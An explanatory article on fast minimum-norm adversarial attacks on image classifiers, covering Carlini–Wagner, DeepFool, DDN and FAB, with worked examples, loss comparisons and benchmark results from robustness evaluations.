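# Fast minimum-norm adversarial attacks, from decoupled direction and norm to primal-dual methods

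## What a minimum-norm attack computes, and what it cost by 2018

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, with a small deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. Researchers construct these examples to test how robust a classifier is, and a natural measure of robustness is the size of the smallest change that works. A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that looks for that smallest change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the attack that became the standard for finding small changes. That attack could require tens of thousands of gradient computations for a single image, while methods from 2018 onwards need hundreds.

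All the attacks discussed here assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute how each output changes with each pixel. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) make this assumption to test a system in the worst case.

### The problem and its four norms

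Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The classifier computes one score (a logit) for each class and picks the class with the highest. The perturbation δ is the change added to x. The margin m is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The inputs where the margin is exactly zero make up the decision boundary. In the form that Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, give it, the problem reads:

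minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 in every entry.

The last condition, the box constraint, keeps the altered image valid. The attack uses the margin instead of the predicted label because the margin changes gradually, while the label jumps between classes and has no gradient. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success; a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class.

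The symbol ‖δ‖ can stand for any of four measures of size. The ℓ0 size is the number of changed entries (not strictly a norm, though usually called one). The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which best matches human perception. The choice matters because a model that resists faint changes spread over the whole image may be easy to fool by strongly altering a handful of pixels.

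### Why a fixed budget is easier

A fixed-budget attack instead takes a maximum size ε as given and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes PGD as a loop that steps along the gradient of some loss and then projects the result, replacing it with the nearest point of the allowed set. Projecting onto a norm ball takes very little computation. The ℓ2 projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε, the ℓ∞ projection clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε, and the ℓ0 projection keeps the ε largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The ℓ1 projection requires a short algorithm, which also takes little computation.

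The constraint in the minimum-norm problem is misclassification, and the shape of the set of misclassified inputs depends on every weight in the network. No formula gives the point in that set nearest to x, since projecting x onto the set is the very problem to be solved. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that the problem is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers. Exact solvers exist for some networks but do not scale to those in common use, so every practical attack is a heuristic. The perturbation an attack returns shows that a change of that size is enough to cause misclassification, but a smaller one may exist, so the distance found is an upper bound on the true minimum.

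The harder problem also has the more informative answer. Solving it is equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε, in the words of Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. Suppose an attack on five correctly classified images returns distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly when perturbations up to a given size are allowed, is then at most 80% at size 0.2 and at most 40% at size 0.5, and one can read off any other threshold from the same five numbers. A PGD run at 0.5 settles only which images fall at 0.5. Each further threshold needs another run, although the evaluator can skip images that already fell at a smaller one. In the timings that Croce and Hein give for their boundary attack's competitors, PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds to cover five thresholds for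 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2 or ℓ∞. (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes; MNIST, which also recurs below, consists of handwritten digits, and ImageNet of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.)

Measuring robust accuracy at several values of ε is useful because the ranking of models changes as ε grows. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and found that moving ε away from the usual benchmark value shifted 17 of them by at least five ranks under ℓ2. For comparison, they also estimated the full curve of robust accuracy against ε using AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of attacks. Because each AutoAttack run gives robust accuracy at only one ε, they had to run it at ten values for every model and interpolate between the results.

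### A two-pixel example

One kind of classifier does allow an exact answer. If the margin is linear in the input, the decision boundary is a flat surface, and the distance to it has a closed form. Take an image of two pixels whose margin is

m(δ) = 1 + 3δ1 + 4δ2,

and leave the box constraint out. At δ = 0 the margin is 1, so the classifier is right. The boundary is the line 3δ1 + 4δ2 = −1, and the gradient of the margin is (3, 4) everywhere.

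How far is the line? That depends on the norm, through what is called the dual norm. The dual of the norm p is the norm q with 1/p + 1/q = 1: ℓ2 is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's. Hölder's inequality states that a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can change a linear function by at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of its gradient. To bring the margin from 1 down to 0, a perturbation therefore needs a size of at least

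margin ÷ dual norm of the gradient,

and for each of these norms some perturbation attains the bound exactly.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Minimal distance | Perturbation that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| ℓ1 | largest entry = 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, −0.25) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−1/7, −1/7) |

The ℓ2 perturbation runs along the gradient, the ℓ1 perturbation changes only the more sensitive pixel, and the ℓ∞ perturbation changes both pixels by the same amount. Under ℓ0, the minimum is one pixel, since changing either one is enough; the dual-norm formula does not apply there. Each perturbation in the table lands exactly on the boundary and must be slightly larger to cross it.

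The box constraint would complicate even this case. If the second pixel had the value 0.1, it could fall by at most 0.1. The first pixel would then have to change by 0.2 to make up the difference, and the ℓ1 distance would rise from 0.25 to 0.3.

A real network's decision boundary is curved, so the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient only estimates the distance to it, and the estimate is good only as far as the gradient stays roughly constant. Several of the fast attacks still use this estimate, recomputing it as they update the input.

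### Three losses, and what rescaling does to them

A gradient attack needs a smooth function that it can increase or decrease to move towards misclassification. Three such functions are common, and they differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the scale of the scores.

An attack raises cross-entropy, the loss that ordinarily trains the network. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class after the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Its gradient gives the true class's score a weight of 1 − p and each other class's score a weight equal to that class's probability. When the network is nearly certain of the true class, all these weights are close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes, which is called saturation.

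The margin has no such factor. Its gradient is simply the gradient of one score minus the gradient of another, however confident the network may be. It does grow and shrink with the scores, however, and Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) in the AutoAttack paper to remove that dependence. With the sign that matches the margin, it is

DLR = margin ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

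A classifier gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all its scores by 10 and then by 100 changes neither its decision on any input nor the minimal perturbations.

| Scores | Margin | DLR | 1 − p, the cross-entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 20 | 0.5 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 500, 300, 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |

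In the last row, an attack on cross-entropy receives a gradient of exactly zero and cannot move. An evaluator who trusted it would report that the model is robust. This is gradient masking, where gradients are uninformative even though small adversarial perturbations exist, and it has happened with published defences. Croce and Hein attacked one such CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ at ε = 8/255, using PGD on cross-entropy, and obtained a robust accuracy of 90.2%. They then divided the network's scores by a million, which changes no decisions, and robust accuracy fell to 12.9% with one step size and 2.5% with another.

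An earlier defence, defensive distillation, had appeared to work because of the same mechanism, since its training method inflates the network's scores. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total absolute score of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the margin, succeeded on every image.

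The margin is thus much safer than cross-entropy, though extreme rescaling could still defeat an attack that depends on the margin's absolute size. The ratio in the two-pixel example doesn't depend on it, because multiplying the margin by ten also multiplies its gradient by ten, so the ℓ2 distance is 10/50, still 0.2.

Croce and Hein ran their own variant of PGD with each loss on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR, where lower means a stronger attack. DLR was only slightly stronger than the margin loss on average, but on single models the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. DLR is therefore useful mainly for avoiding the margin loss's worst failures. On models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

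The denominator of DLR can be zero, in which case *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets the loss to zero by convention. The denominator also needs a third-highest score, which a two-class classifier doesn't have. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks two-class models that recognise marks on ballots, therefore keeps only the numerator, which is the margin. DLR also ignores every class ranked below the third, so *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a margin between probabilities instead of scores, since each probability depends on all the scores.

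### Carlini–Wagner and the search for a penalty weight

Before 2018 the tightest attacks dealt with the misclassification constraint by giving it up as a constraint. They added it to the objective as a penalty. In its untargeted ℓ2 form, the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0),

where the penalty weight c sets how much misclassification counts against size. Once the input has crossed the boundary the second term is zero and only the size is left to reduce. A change of variables takes care of the box: each pixel becomes ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and a standard optimiser (Adam) adjusts w freely.

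The result depends on c. If c is too small, the objective is lowest near the original image, even with the penalty included; in the two-pixel example, any c below 0.08 leaves the input correctly classified. If c is too large, the first steps follow the direction in which the margin falls fastest, with little weight on the perturbation's size, and the search tends to end at a needlessly large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that succeeds is usually a good choice. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one found over all weights, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. The attack finds this c by binary search, running the full optimisation again at each candidate.

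A single value of the weight c cannot replace all this work, because images differ widely in the weight they need. In 2018, Rony and colleagues collected the best weights the attack found on MNIST images, which ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Models trained on adversarial examples often needed higher weights than ordinary ones, so a value tuned on one model does not carry over to another either. The right c also depends on the scale of a network's scores, since multiplying the scores by 100 divides the right c by 100.

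The weight is also why cross-entropy works poorly in this attack, even when its gradient does not vanish entirely. Carlini and Wagner measured that gradient at about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the adversarial example. They compared seven losses on MNIST, allowing 20 binary-search steps of 10,000 iterations each. For random target classes, the average ℓ2 distance was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin.

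Carlini and Wagner used different algorithms for the ℓ∞ and ℓ0 norms. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry, so plain gradient descent lowers one entry while another rises, then does the reverse. They replaced the norm with a penalty on every entry above a threshold τ and lowered τ by a tenth each time the search got all entries below it. The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, so they ran the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least, until the attack failed. Both procedures add an outer loop to an optimisation that already needed a lot of computation.

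The setting that became standard for the ℓ2 attack runs 9 searches over c, with up to 10,000 iterations each. Early stopping keeps the total below 90,000. Rony and colleagues measured an average of 54,007 gradient computations per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Scionis and colleagues count each pass as one query, so by their method the MNIST figure would be about 108,000 queries. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours on one graphics card.

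Whether that is too slow depends on the purpose. Carlini and Wagner argued that their attacks were fast enough for any real adversary, since none took longer than a few minutes per image and an adversary may need only one. The running time is a bigger problem for an evaluator with thousands of images and dozens of models, and it makes the attacks impractical for adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples at every training step. Stopping early leads to much larger perturbations. With a single weight and 100 iterations, and with the weight and learning rate tuned for the dataset, the attack's mean ℓ2 distance on ImageNet was 0.99, about twice the 0.47 it reached at full length.

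### DeepFool, fast and usually looser

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already introduced a faster alternative, which repeatedly applies the closed form for linear classifiers. At each step, the algorithm replaces each class's score with its linear approximation at the current point, uses the margin-over-dual-norm formula to compute the distance to the boundary with every other class, and moves to the nearest of these linearized boundaries. Once the label changes, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the true boundary. On the two-pixel example, a single step gives the exact answer. DeepFool doesn't need to search for a penalty weight, and replacing one dual norm with another adapts it to other ℓp norms. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for the older penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues.

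The algorithm's weakness is that each jump after the first aims for the boundary nearest to where the last one ended, with nothing to draw the search back towards x. The algorithm also stops at the first misclassified point it meets. The paper that introduced it states that it is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

The resulting loss of tightness varies with the model, and the published comparisons conflict. Carlini and Wagner reported mean ℓ2 distances for DeepFool of 2.11 on MNIST and 0.91 on ImageNet, against 1.36 and 0.32 for their own attack. Rony and colleagues also found DeepFool worse on MNIST, with a median of 2.29 against 1.41, and it found no adversarial example within 100 iterations for a quarter of the images. On ImageNet, however, they found that DeepFool had the lower median, 0.27 against 0.40, and used an average of 41 gradient computations against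 21,309. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the procedure, since Carlini and Wagner approximated their best case on ImageNet by attacking 100 target classes per image, and the two groups used different implementations of DeepFool. DeepFool did much worse than Carlini–Wagner on adversarially trained networks, whose robustness people most want to measure. On one such MNIST model, its median distance was 5.29, against 2.11 for Carlini–Wagner.

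## DDN (2018): a norm that grows or shrinks at every step

In 2018 Rony and colleagues proposed Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack that has no penalty weight. With as few as 100 gradient computations, it finds perturbations nearly as small as Carlini–Wagner's, or smaller. At each step the attack fixes the length of the perturbation, much as a fixed-budget attack would, and searches only for a better direction. It then makes the next perturbation slightly shorter if the network misclassifies the current image, and slightly longer if not.

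### One iteration, line by line

The attack keeps a perturbation δ, which starts at zero, and a length ε, which starts at 1. One iteration of the untargeted version goes as follows.

1. Run the current image x + δ through the network, note whether the predicted label is wrong, and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image.
2. Rescale that gradient to length α, the step size, and add it to δ.
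3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the label in line 1 was wrong, and by 1 + γ if it was right.
4. Rescale δ to a length of exactly ε.
5. Clip every pixel of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1 and, optionally, round it to the nearest of the 256 levels that an 8-bit image can hold.

After the last iteration, the attack returns the misclassified image with the smallest perturbation among all those it has visited, which need not be the last one. A targeted attack computes the cross-entropy for the target class and steps down the gradient instead of up. (The paper's text and illustration have each step start from the rescaled image, while its pseudocode carries over the unrescaled sum of all earlier steps.)

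Line 3 reuses the prediction from line 1, so each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass. A run of 100 iterations computes 100 gradients, or makes 200 queries if each pass counts as a query.

Line 4 undoes the gradient step's change to the length of δ and keeps only the change in direction. This moves the image around a sphere centred on x, towards points with higher loss. Once the direction leads deeper into the misclassified region, a shorter perturbation may be enough to reach it, and line 3 tries one.

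The step size α controls how far the direction can turn. It starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to 0.01 in the last iteration. For a perturbation of length 0.2, a sideways step of length 1 turns the direction by about 79 degrees, and one of length 0.01 turns it by about 3 degrees. The attack therefore tries very different directions early on before making only small corrections at the end.

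### What takes the place of the penalty weight

Carlini–Wagner adds the size of the perturbation to the loss, so their relative scale determines where the search ends. DDN uses the loss only to choose a direction. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant has no effect, because line 2 sets the gradient's length to α. The size of the perturbation depends only on whether the predicted label is right or wrong at each step. DDN therefore needs no penalty weight and no search to find one.

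The fixed step length also makes cross-entropy, which had worked poorly as a penalty, usable here, because each step has the same length whether the raw gradient is tiny or huge. Rony and colleagues also point out that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can far outweigh the size term when the two are added together. DDN avoids this problem because it doesn't add them.

DDN has its own settings (the starting norm, γ, the step sizes and the number of iterations), but they need much less tuning than a penalty weight. Rony and colleagues used one starting norm, one γ and one range of step sizes for all three datasets, whereas the shortened Carlini–Wagner runs needed tuning for each dataset.

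The search settles where the sphere of radius ε just touches the decision boundary. At such a tangent point the gradient has the same direction as δ, so the step in line 2 changes only the length of δ, and line 4 cancels that change. From then on the direction stays put and the norm alternates between growing and shrinking. One increase and one decrease multiply it by

(1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ²,

which is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.05 the norm drifts down by 0.25% every two steps. Without this drift the attack would keep testing the same two lengths, one on either side of the boundary. With it, each round tests a slightly shorter perturbation. If the boundary is curved, the sphere may touch it at a point that is only locally the nearest, so DDN's distance remains an upper bound.

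### Why γ is about 0.05

Rony and colleagues chose γ so that 100 iterations would be enough to reach the smallest perturbation an 8-bit image allows. That perturbation changes one pixel by one level and has a norm of 1/255. Because of the rounding in line 5, the attack doesn't have to shrink the norm all the way to 1/255. A change of less than 1.5/255 already rounds down to one level. Starting from ε₀ and shrinking K times in a row, the norm must therefore satisfy

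ε₀(1 − γ)^K < 1.5/255 ≈ 0.00588.

Solving for γ with ε₀ = 1 and K = 100 gives

γ > 1 − 0.00588^(1/100) ≈ 0.0501.

Their value of 0.05 narrowly misses this bound, since 0.95 to the power 100 is 0.00592. The first iteration also always enlarges the norm, because the original image is correctly classified. Neither detail matters much in practice, as few images lie one level away from misclassification. The same formula would allow a γ of about 0.017 for 300 iterations and 0.005 for 1,000, but Rony and colleagues kept 0.05 for the longer runs too. Foolbox, a widely used attack library, also defaults to a starting norm of 1, 100 steps and γ = 0.05.

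### The two-pixel example again

In the earlier example the margin is 1 + 3δ1 + 4δ2 and the true ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.2. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is parallel to the margin's gradient, so DDN finds the right direction, (−0.6, −0.8), in its first step. Everything after that is a search over the norm. Leaving out clipping and rounding, it runs like this:

| Iteration | Norm ε | Margin | Misclassified? |
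|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 (not yet in use) | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1.05 | −4.25 | yes |
| 33 | 0.2034 | −0.017 | yes |
| 34 | 0.1932 | 0.034 | no |
| 35 | 0.2029 | −0.014 | yes |
| 45 | 0.2004 | −0.002 | yes |
| 47 | 0.1999 | 0.001 | no |
| 48 | 0.2099 | −0.049 | yes |
| 86 | 0.2001 | −0.001 | yes |

The norm first rises to 1.05 and then shrinks 32 times in a row, down to 0.2034. One more decrease takes it to 0.1932, which is too short, and the next increase brings it back to 0.2029. The norm keeps alternating this way, and its upper value drifts slowly down to 0.2004 by iteration 45. Two iterations later the upper value falls short of the boundary, so the norm grows twice in a row, to 0.2099, and the drift starts again. The best perturbation in 100 iterations has length 0.2001, within 0.1% of the minimum.

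DDN used a third of its iterations just reducing the norm from its starting value to near the boundary. Increasing the norm can take just as long. If an image's nearest adversarial example lies at distance 5, DDN needs 33 increases to reach it from a starting norm of 1. On a real network, DDN also has to find the direction during these iterations.

Rounding to 256 levels would limit how small the perturbation could get. If both original pixel values are already at one of these levels, the smallest perturbation that works changes them by 32 and 40 levels and has a length of 0.2009. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images in all their experiments and mention no rounding for the other attacks, so the comparison may be slightly unfavourable to DDN.

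### Distances and running times on 1,000 images

The main experiment attacked 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It used small networks with the same architectures as Carlini and Wagner's for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the standard Inception-v3 for ImageNet. In the untargeted results below, running times are totals for all 1,000 images on one graphics card, and means cover only successful attacks.

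| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Success | Mean ℓ2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 54,007 | 100% | 1.3961 | 857 s |
| | DDN | 100 | 100% | 1.4563 | 1.5 s |
| | DDN | 1,000 | 100% | 1.4240 | 14.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 36,009 | 100% | 0.1543 | 1,793 s |
| | DDN | 100 | 100% | 0.1503 | 4.7 s |
| | DDN | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1480 | 47.6 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 21,309 | 100% | 0.4692 | 127,756 s |
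| | DDN | 100 | 99.6% | 0.3831 | 594 s |
| | DDN | 1,000 | 100% | 0.3617 | 5,934 s |

On CIFAR-10, DDN found slightly smaller perturbations with 100 gradients than Carlini–Wagner found with 36,000. On ImageNet, its perturbations were 18% smaller and it ran about 215 times as fast, although it failed on 4 images in 1,000 until it was given 300 iterations. On MNIST, however, DDN's perturbations were about 4% larger than Carlini–Wagner's after 100 iterations and still 2% larger after 1,000.

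Carlini–Wagner did worse than DDN on every dataset when it was also limited to 100 iterations. On MNIST, its mean distance was 1.59 with a single penalty weight and 1.74 with four weights of 25 iterations each. The ImageNet comparison is less even than it looks, because early stopping ended the single-weight runs after 48 gradients on average.

DDN beat Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet but did not always find the smallest perturbation. On the same network, DeepFool's median distance was 0.27, while DDN's was still 0.32 after 1,000 iterations. DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, but its median already counts those failures as very large distances. At least half of the images therefore had adversarial examples within 0.27, and DDN did not find one that close for every such image.

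The comparison also depends on the network. On a larger undefended CIFAR-10 network, DDN's perturbations averaged 0.143 after 1,000 iterations, slightly larger than Carlini–Wagner's 0.134. On networks trained to be robust, DDN found smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner. Rony and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples, and for each image they also recorded the smallest perturbation found by DDN, Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool. These best results averaged 1.69, compared with 1.84 for DDN alone and 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner alone. At a perturbation size of 1.5, the network's robust accuracy was 69.9% against DDN, 73.0% against Carlini–Wagner and 67.3% against the three attacks together. Even DDN, the best single attack, averaged about 9% above the combined best results, which is a good reason to run more than one attack.

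DDN is also fast enough for adversarial training. An MNIST network that Rony and colleagues trained on DDN examples had 87.2% robust accuracy at the same perturbation size. It outperformed the Madry network, but that network had been trained against ℓ∞ rather than ℓ2 perturbations.

### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Rony and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image and 100 random classes for each ImageNet image. They report one average over all targets and another over only the hardest target for each image, which they call the least likely class.

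| Dataset | Attack | Mean ℓ2, all targets | Mean ℓ2, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, full length | 1.9481 | 2.5370 |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 1.9763 | 2.6008 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.9511 | 2.5348 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, full length | 0.2798 | 0.3905 |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 0.2925 | 0.4170 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 0.2867 | 0.4050 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, full length | 0.96 | 2.22 |
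| | DDN, 100 iterations | 1.0260 | 1.7074 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 0.8444 | 1.2240 |

DDN's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappears in this setting. With 100 iterations, its perturbations were 5% larger than Carlini–Wagner's over all targets and 7% larger on the hardest one, and 1,000 iterations narrowed the gap without closing it. On ImageNet, DDN with 100 iterations beat Carlini–Wagner only on the hardest target, although the paper describes it as superior. Over all targets, it needed 300 iterations to get below Carlini–Wagner's distance. The ImageNet figures for Carlini–Wagner come from the original 2016 publication, not from a new run, so differences in images or networks may account for part of the gap.

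The weakness of a short penalty search is clearest when the target class is hard to reach. With one penalty weight and 100 iterations, Carlini–Wagner reached the hardest class for 32% of the MNIST images and 66% of the ImageNet images. DDN reached it for 100% and 99.5%, respectively, with the same number of iterations.

### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

DDN's inventors entered it in a public competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference and came first among 96 participants in the untargeted track and third among 63 in the targeted track. This result is weaker evidence for DDN than it sounds, because DDN needs white-box access and competitors had none. For each image, they could submit up to 1,000 inputs to the model under attack and saw only its decisions, not its gradients (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*).

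Rony and Hafemann therefore ran DDN on 11 networks of their own, because adversarial examples for one network tend to work on others. From each network they took two perturbations, one by DDN and one by the older single-step fast gradient method, and kept only the directions. They then searched along each direction for the point where the attacked model changed its decision. Finally, they refined the shortest result with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's decisions. In the targeted track, this procedure often found no adversarial example, so they submitted a training image of the target class instead. Brendel and colleagues give scores for complete entries, so DDN's own contribution is unknown. Rony and Hafemann observed that directions from adversarially trained networks transferred better than those from ordinary ones.

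### Starting norm, number of steps and other limits

Since the norm changes by only 5% per iteration, the starting norm and the number of iterations determine which distances DDN can reach. An earlier version of Foolbox defaulted to 10 steps instead of 100, with the same starting norm of 1. One increase followed by nine decreases brings the norm to about 0.66, five times DDN's median distance on the small CIFAR-10 network. A user who kept that default could have concluded that such a network was far more robust than it is.

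A very small starting norm causes the opposite problem. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_ddn*, which makes another library's version of DDN available, documents a default starting norm of 8/255, or about 0.03. From there, the norm needs 78 increases of 5% to reach 1.4, a typical distance on the ordinary MNIST network. In that version, γ also decays during the run, which slows the growth further.

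In 2021 Liu and Cao, in *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, measured the effect of the number of iterations and proposed a remedy. Their variant adapts γ itself. If the last two images were both misclassified or both correctly classified, the boundary is probably still some way off, and γ grows. If the two differ, the search has just crossed the boundary, and γ shrinks. Their mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks were:

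| Attack | Iterations | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 50 | 1.5095 | 0.1900 | 0.5116 |
| DDN | 100 | 1.4470 | 0.1676 | 0.4769 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.4346 | 0.1655 | 0.4497 |
| Adaptive γ | 50 | 1.4572 | 0.1679 | 0.4809 |
| Adaptive γ | 1,000 | 1.4347 | 0.1655 | 0.4469 |

With 50 iterations, DDN cannot bring the norm below about 0.085, which helps to explain why its mean norm on CIFAR-10 was 13% higher than with 100. Adapting γ removes nearly all of that excess at 50 iterations but makes almost no difference at 1,000. Liu and Cao chose the starting value of γ separately for each dataset and left DDN at its original setting, so some of the gain at 50 iterations may come from tuning. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, 100 iterations were too few for either method. DDN's mean distance fell from 0.77 with 100 iterations to 0.62 with 1,000.

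Some robust networks also need the longer run. In 2020 Rony and colleagues ran DDN with both budgets on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The longer run reduced the median distance by less than 2% on the three CIFAR-10 networks and the ordinary MNIST network. On CROWN-IBP, an MNIST network trained for verifiable robustness under ℓ∞, it reduced the median distance from 1.46 to 0.97 and raised the success rate from 94.3% to 99.3%. An evaluator who stopped at 100 iterations would have overstated that network's median distance by about 50%. It is worth repeating a DDN evaluation with more iterations to see whether the distances still fall. The longer run has to start from scratch, because the step size has shrunk to 0.01 by the end of the shorter one.

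DDN can still fail because it uses cross-entropy. Rescaling makes a very small gradient usable, but it doesn't help if the gradient has rounded to exactly zero, as in the earlier example of inflated scores. Pintor and colleagues chose the margin as the loss for FMN, their 2021 successor to DDN, because saturation affects it less.

The most restrictive limit of DDN is that it works only for ℓ2. Pintor and colleagues attribute this to line 4, which always rescales the perturbation to a length of exactly ε. In their view, this hinders the search under other norms, especially sparse ones. Rescaling doesn't help under ℓ0 because multiplying a perturbation by 0.95 leaves the number of changed pixels the same. The two-pixel example shows the problem under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. If ε were measured in either norm and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, every step would still follow the gradient and rescaling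 would preserve its direction, so the search would reach the boundary at (−0.12, −0.16) as before. That perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 0.28, although 0.25 is enough, and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.16, although 0.143 is enough. More iterations would not help, because the direction never changes.

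## FAB and Brendel–Bethge (2019): following the decision boundary

Two attacks from July 2019 avoid DDN's restriction to ℓ2 by working with the decision boundary. At each step they replace the boundary near the current image with a flat surface, then compute where on that surface to go under the chosen norm. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein handles ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The attack that Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) present in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, usually called Brendel–Bethge after its first and last authors, handles the same three norms and ℓ0. FAB starts from the original image, whereas Brendel–Bethge starts from an image that the network already misclassifies.

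### One iteration of FAB

Let x be the original image, y its correct class and z the current image, which starts at x. For each wrong class k, let g_k(z) be the classifier's score for y minus its score for k. The true boundary with class k is the set of images where g_k is zero. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Compute every g_k(z) and its gradient. The linear approximation at z turns each boundary into a hyperplane, the set of images u with g_k(z) + ∇g_k(z)·(u − z) = 0.
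2. Pick the class whose hyperplane is nearest to z, using the distance |g_k(z)| ÷ ‖∇g_k(z)‖_q, where q is the dual norm.
3. Find the point P(z) on that hyperplane nearest to z, and the point P(x) on it nearest to x, both with every pixel between 0 and 1.
4. Let a be the distance from z to P(z) and b the distance from x to P(x). Set α = min(a/(a + b), α_max) and move to (1 − α)·[z + η(P(z) − z)] + α·[x + η(P(x) − x)], then clip the result to the pixel range.
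5. If the network misclassifies the new z, save it if it is the closest to x so far, then replace it with 0.1x + 0.9z.

DeepFool uses only the projection of z. FAB adds a second projection, P(x), which draws the next iterate towards x. If the boundary were flat, P(x) would be the closest adversarial example to x. But the linear approximation holds only near z, and x may be far away. The weight α on P(x) is therefore small when z is close to the boundary, and it never exceeds α_max, which Croce and Hein set to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

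The factor η is slightly above 1, so that the step overshoots the estimated boundary and is more likely to cross the real one. Croce and Hein used 1.05 on the two smaller datasets. Step 5 then moves the image back toward x, keeping a fraction β of the perturbation. They set β to 0.9 in all their experiments, so the image moves a tenth of the way back, usually to the correctly classified side, and the next iteration approaches the boundary again from there.

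After the last iteration, the best image found is usually a little beyond the boundary, so a final search moves it back toward x along a straight line. If the rival class leads by r at the best image and the true class leads by g at x, the search tries the point a fraction r/(r + g) of the way back, where the two classes would tie if the gap between them changed linearly. (The paper's formula has a sign error in the denominator.) The new point then replaces whichever end of the segment is on the same side of the boundary. The search takes three such steps, each requiring one forward pass.

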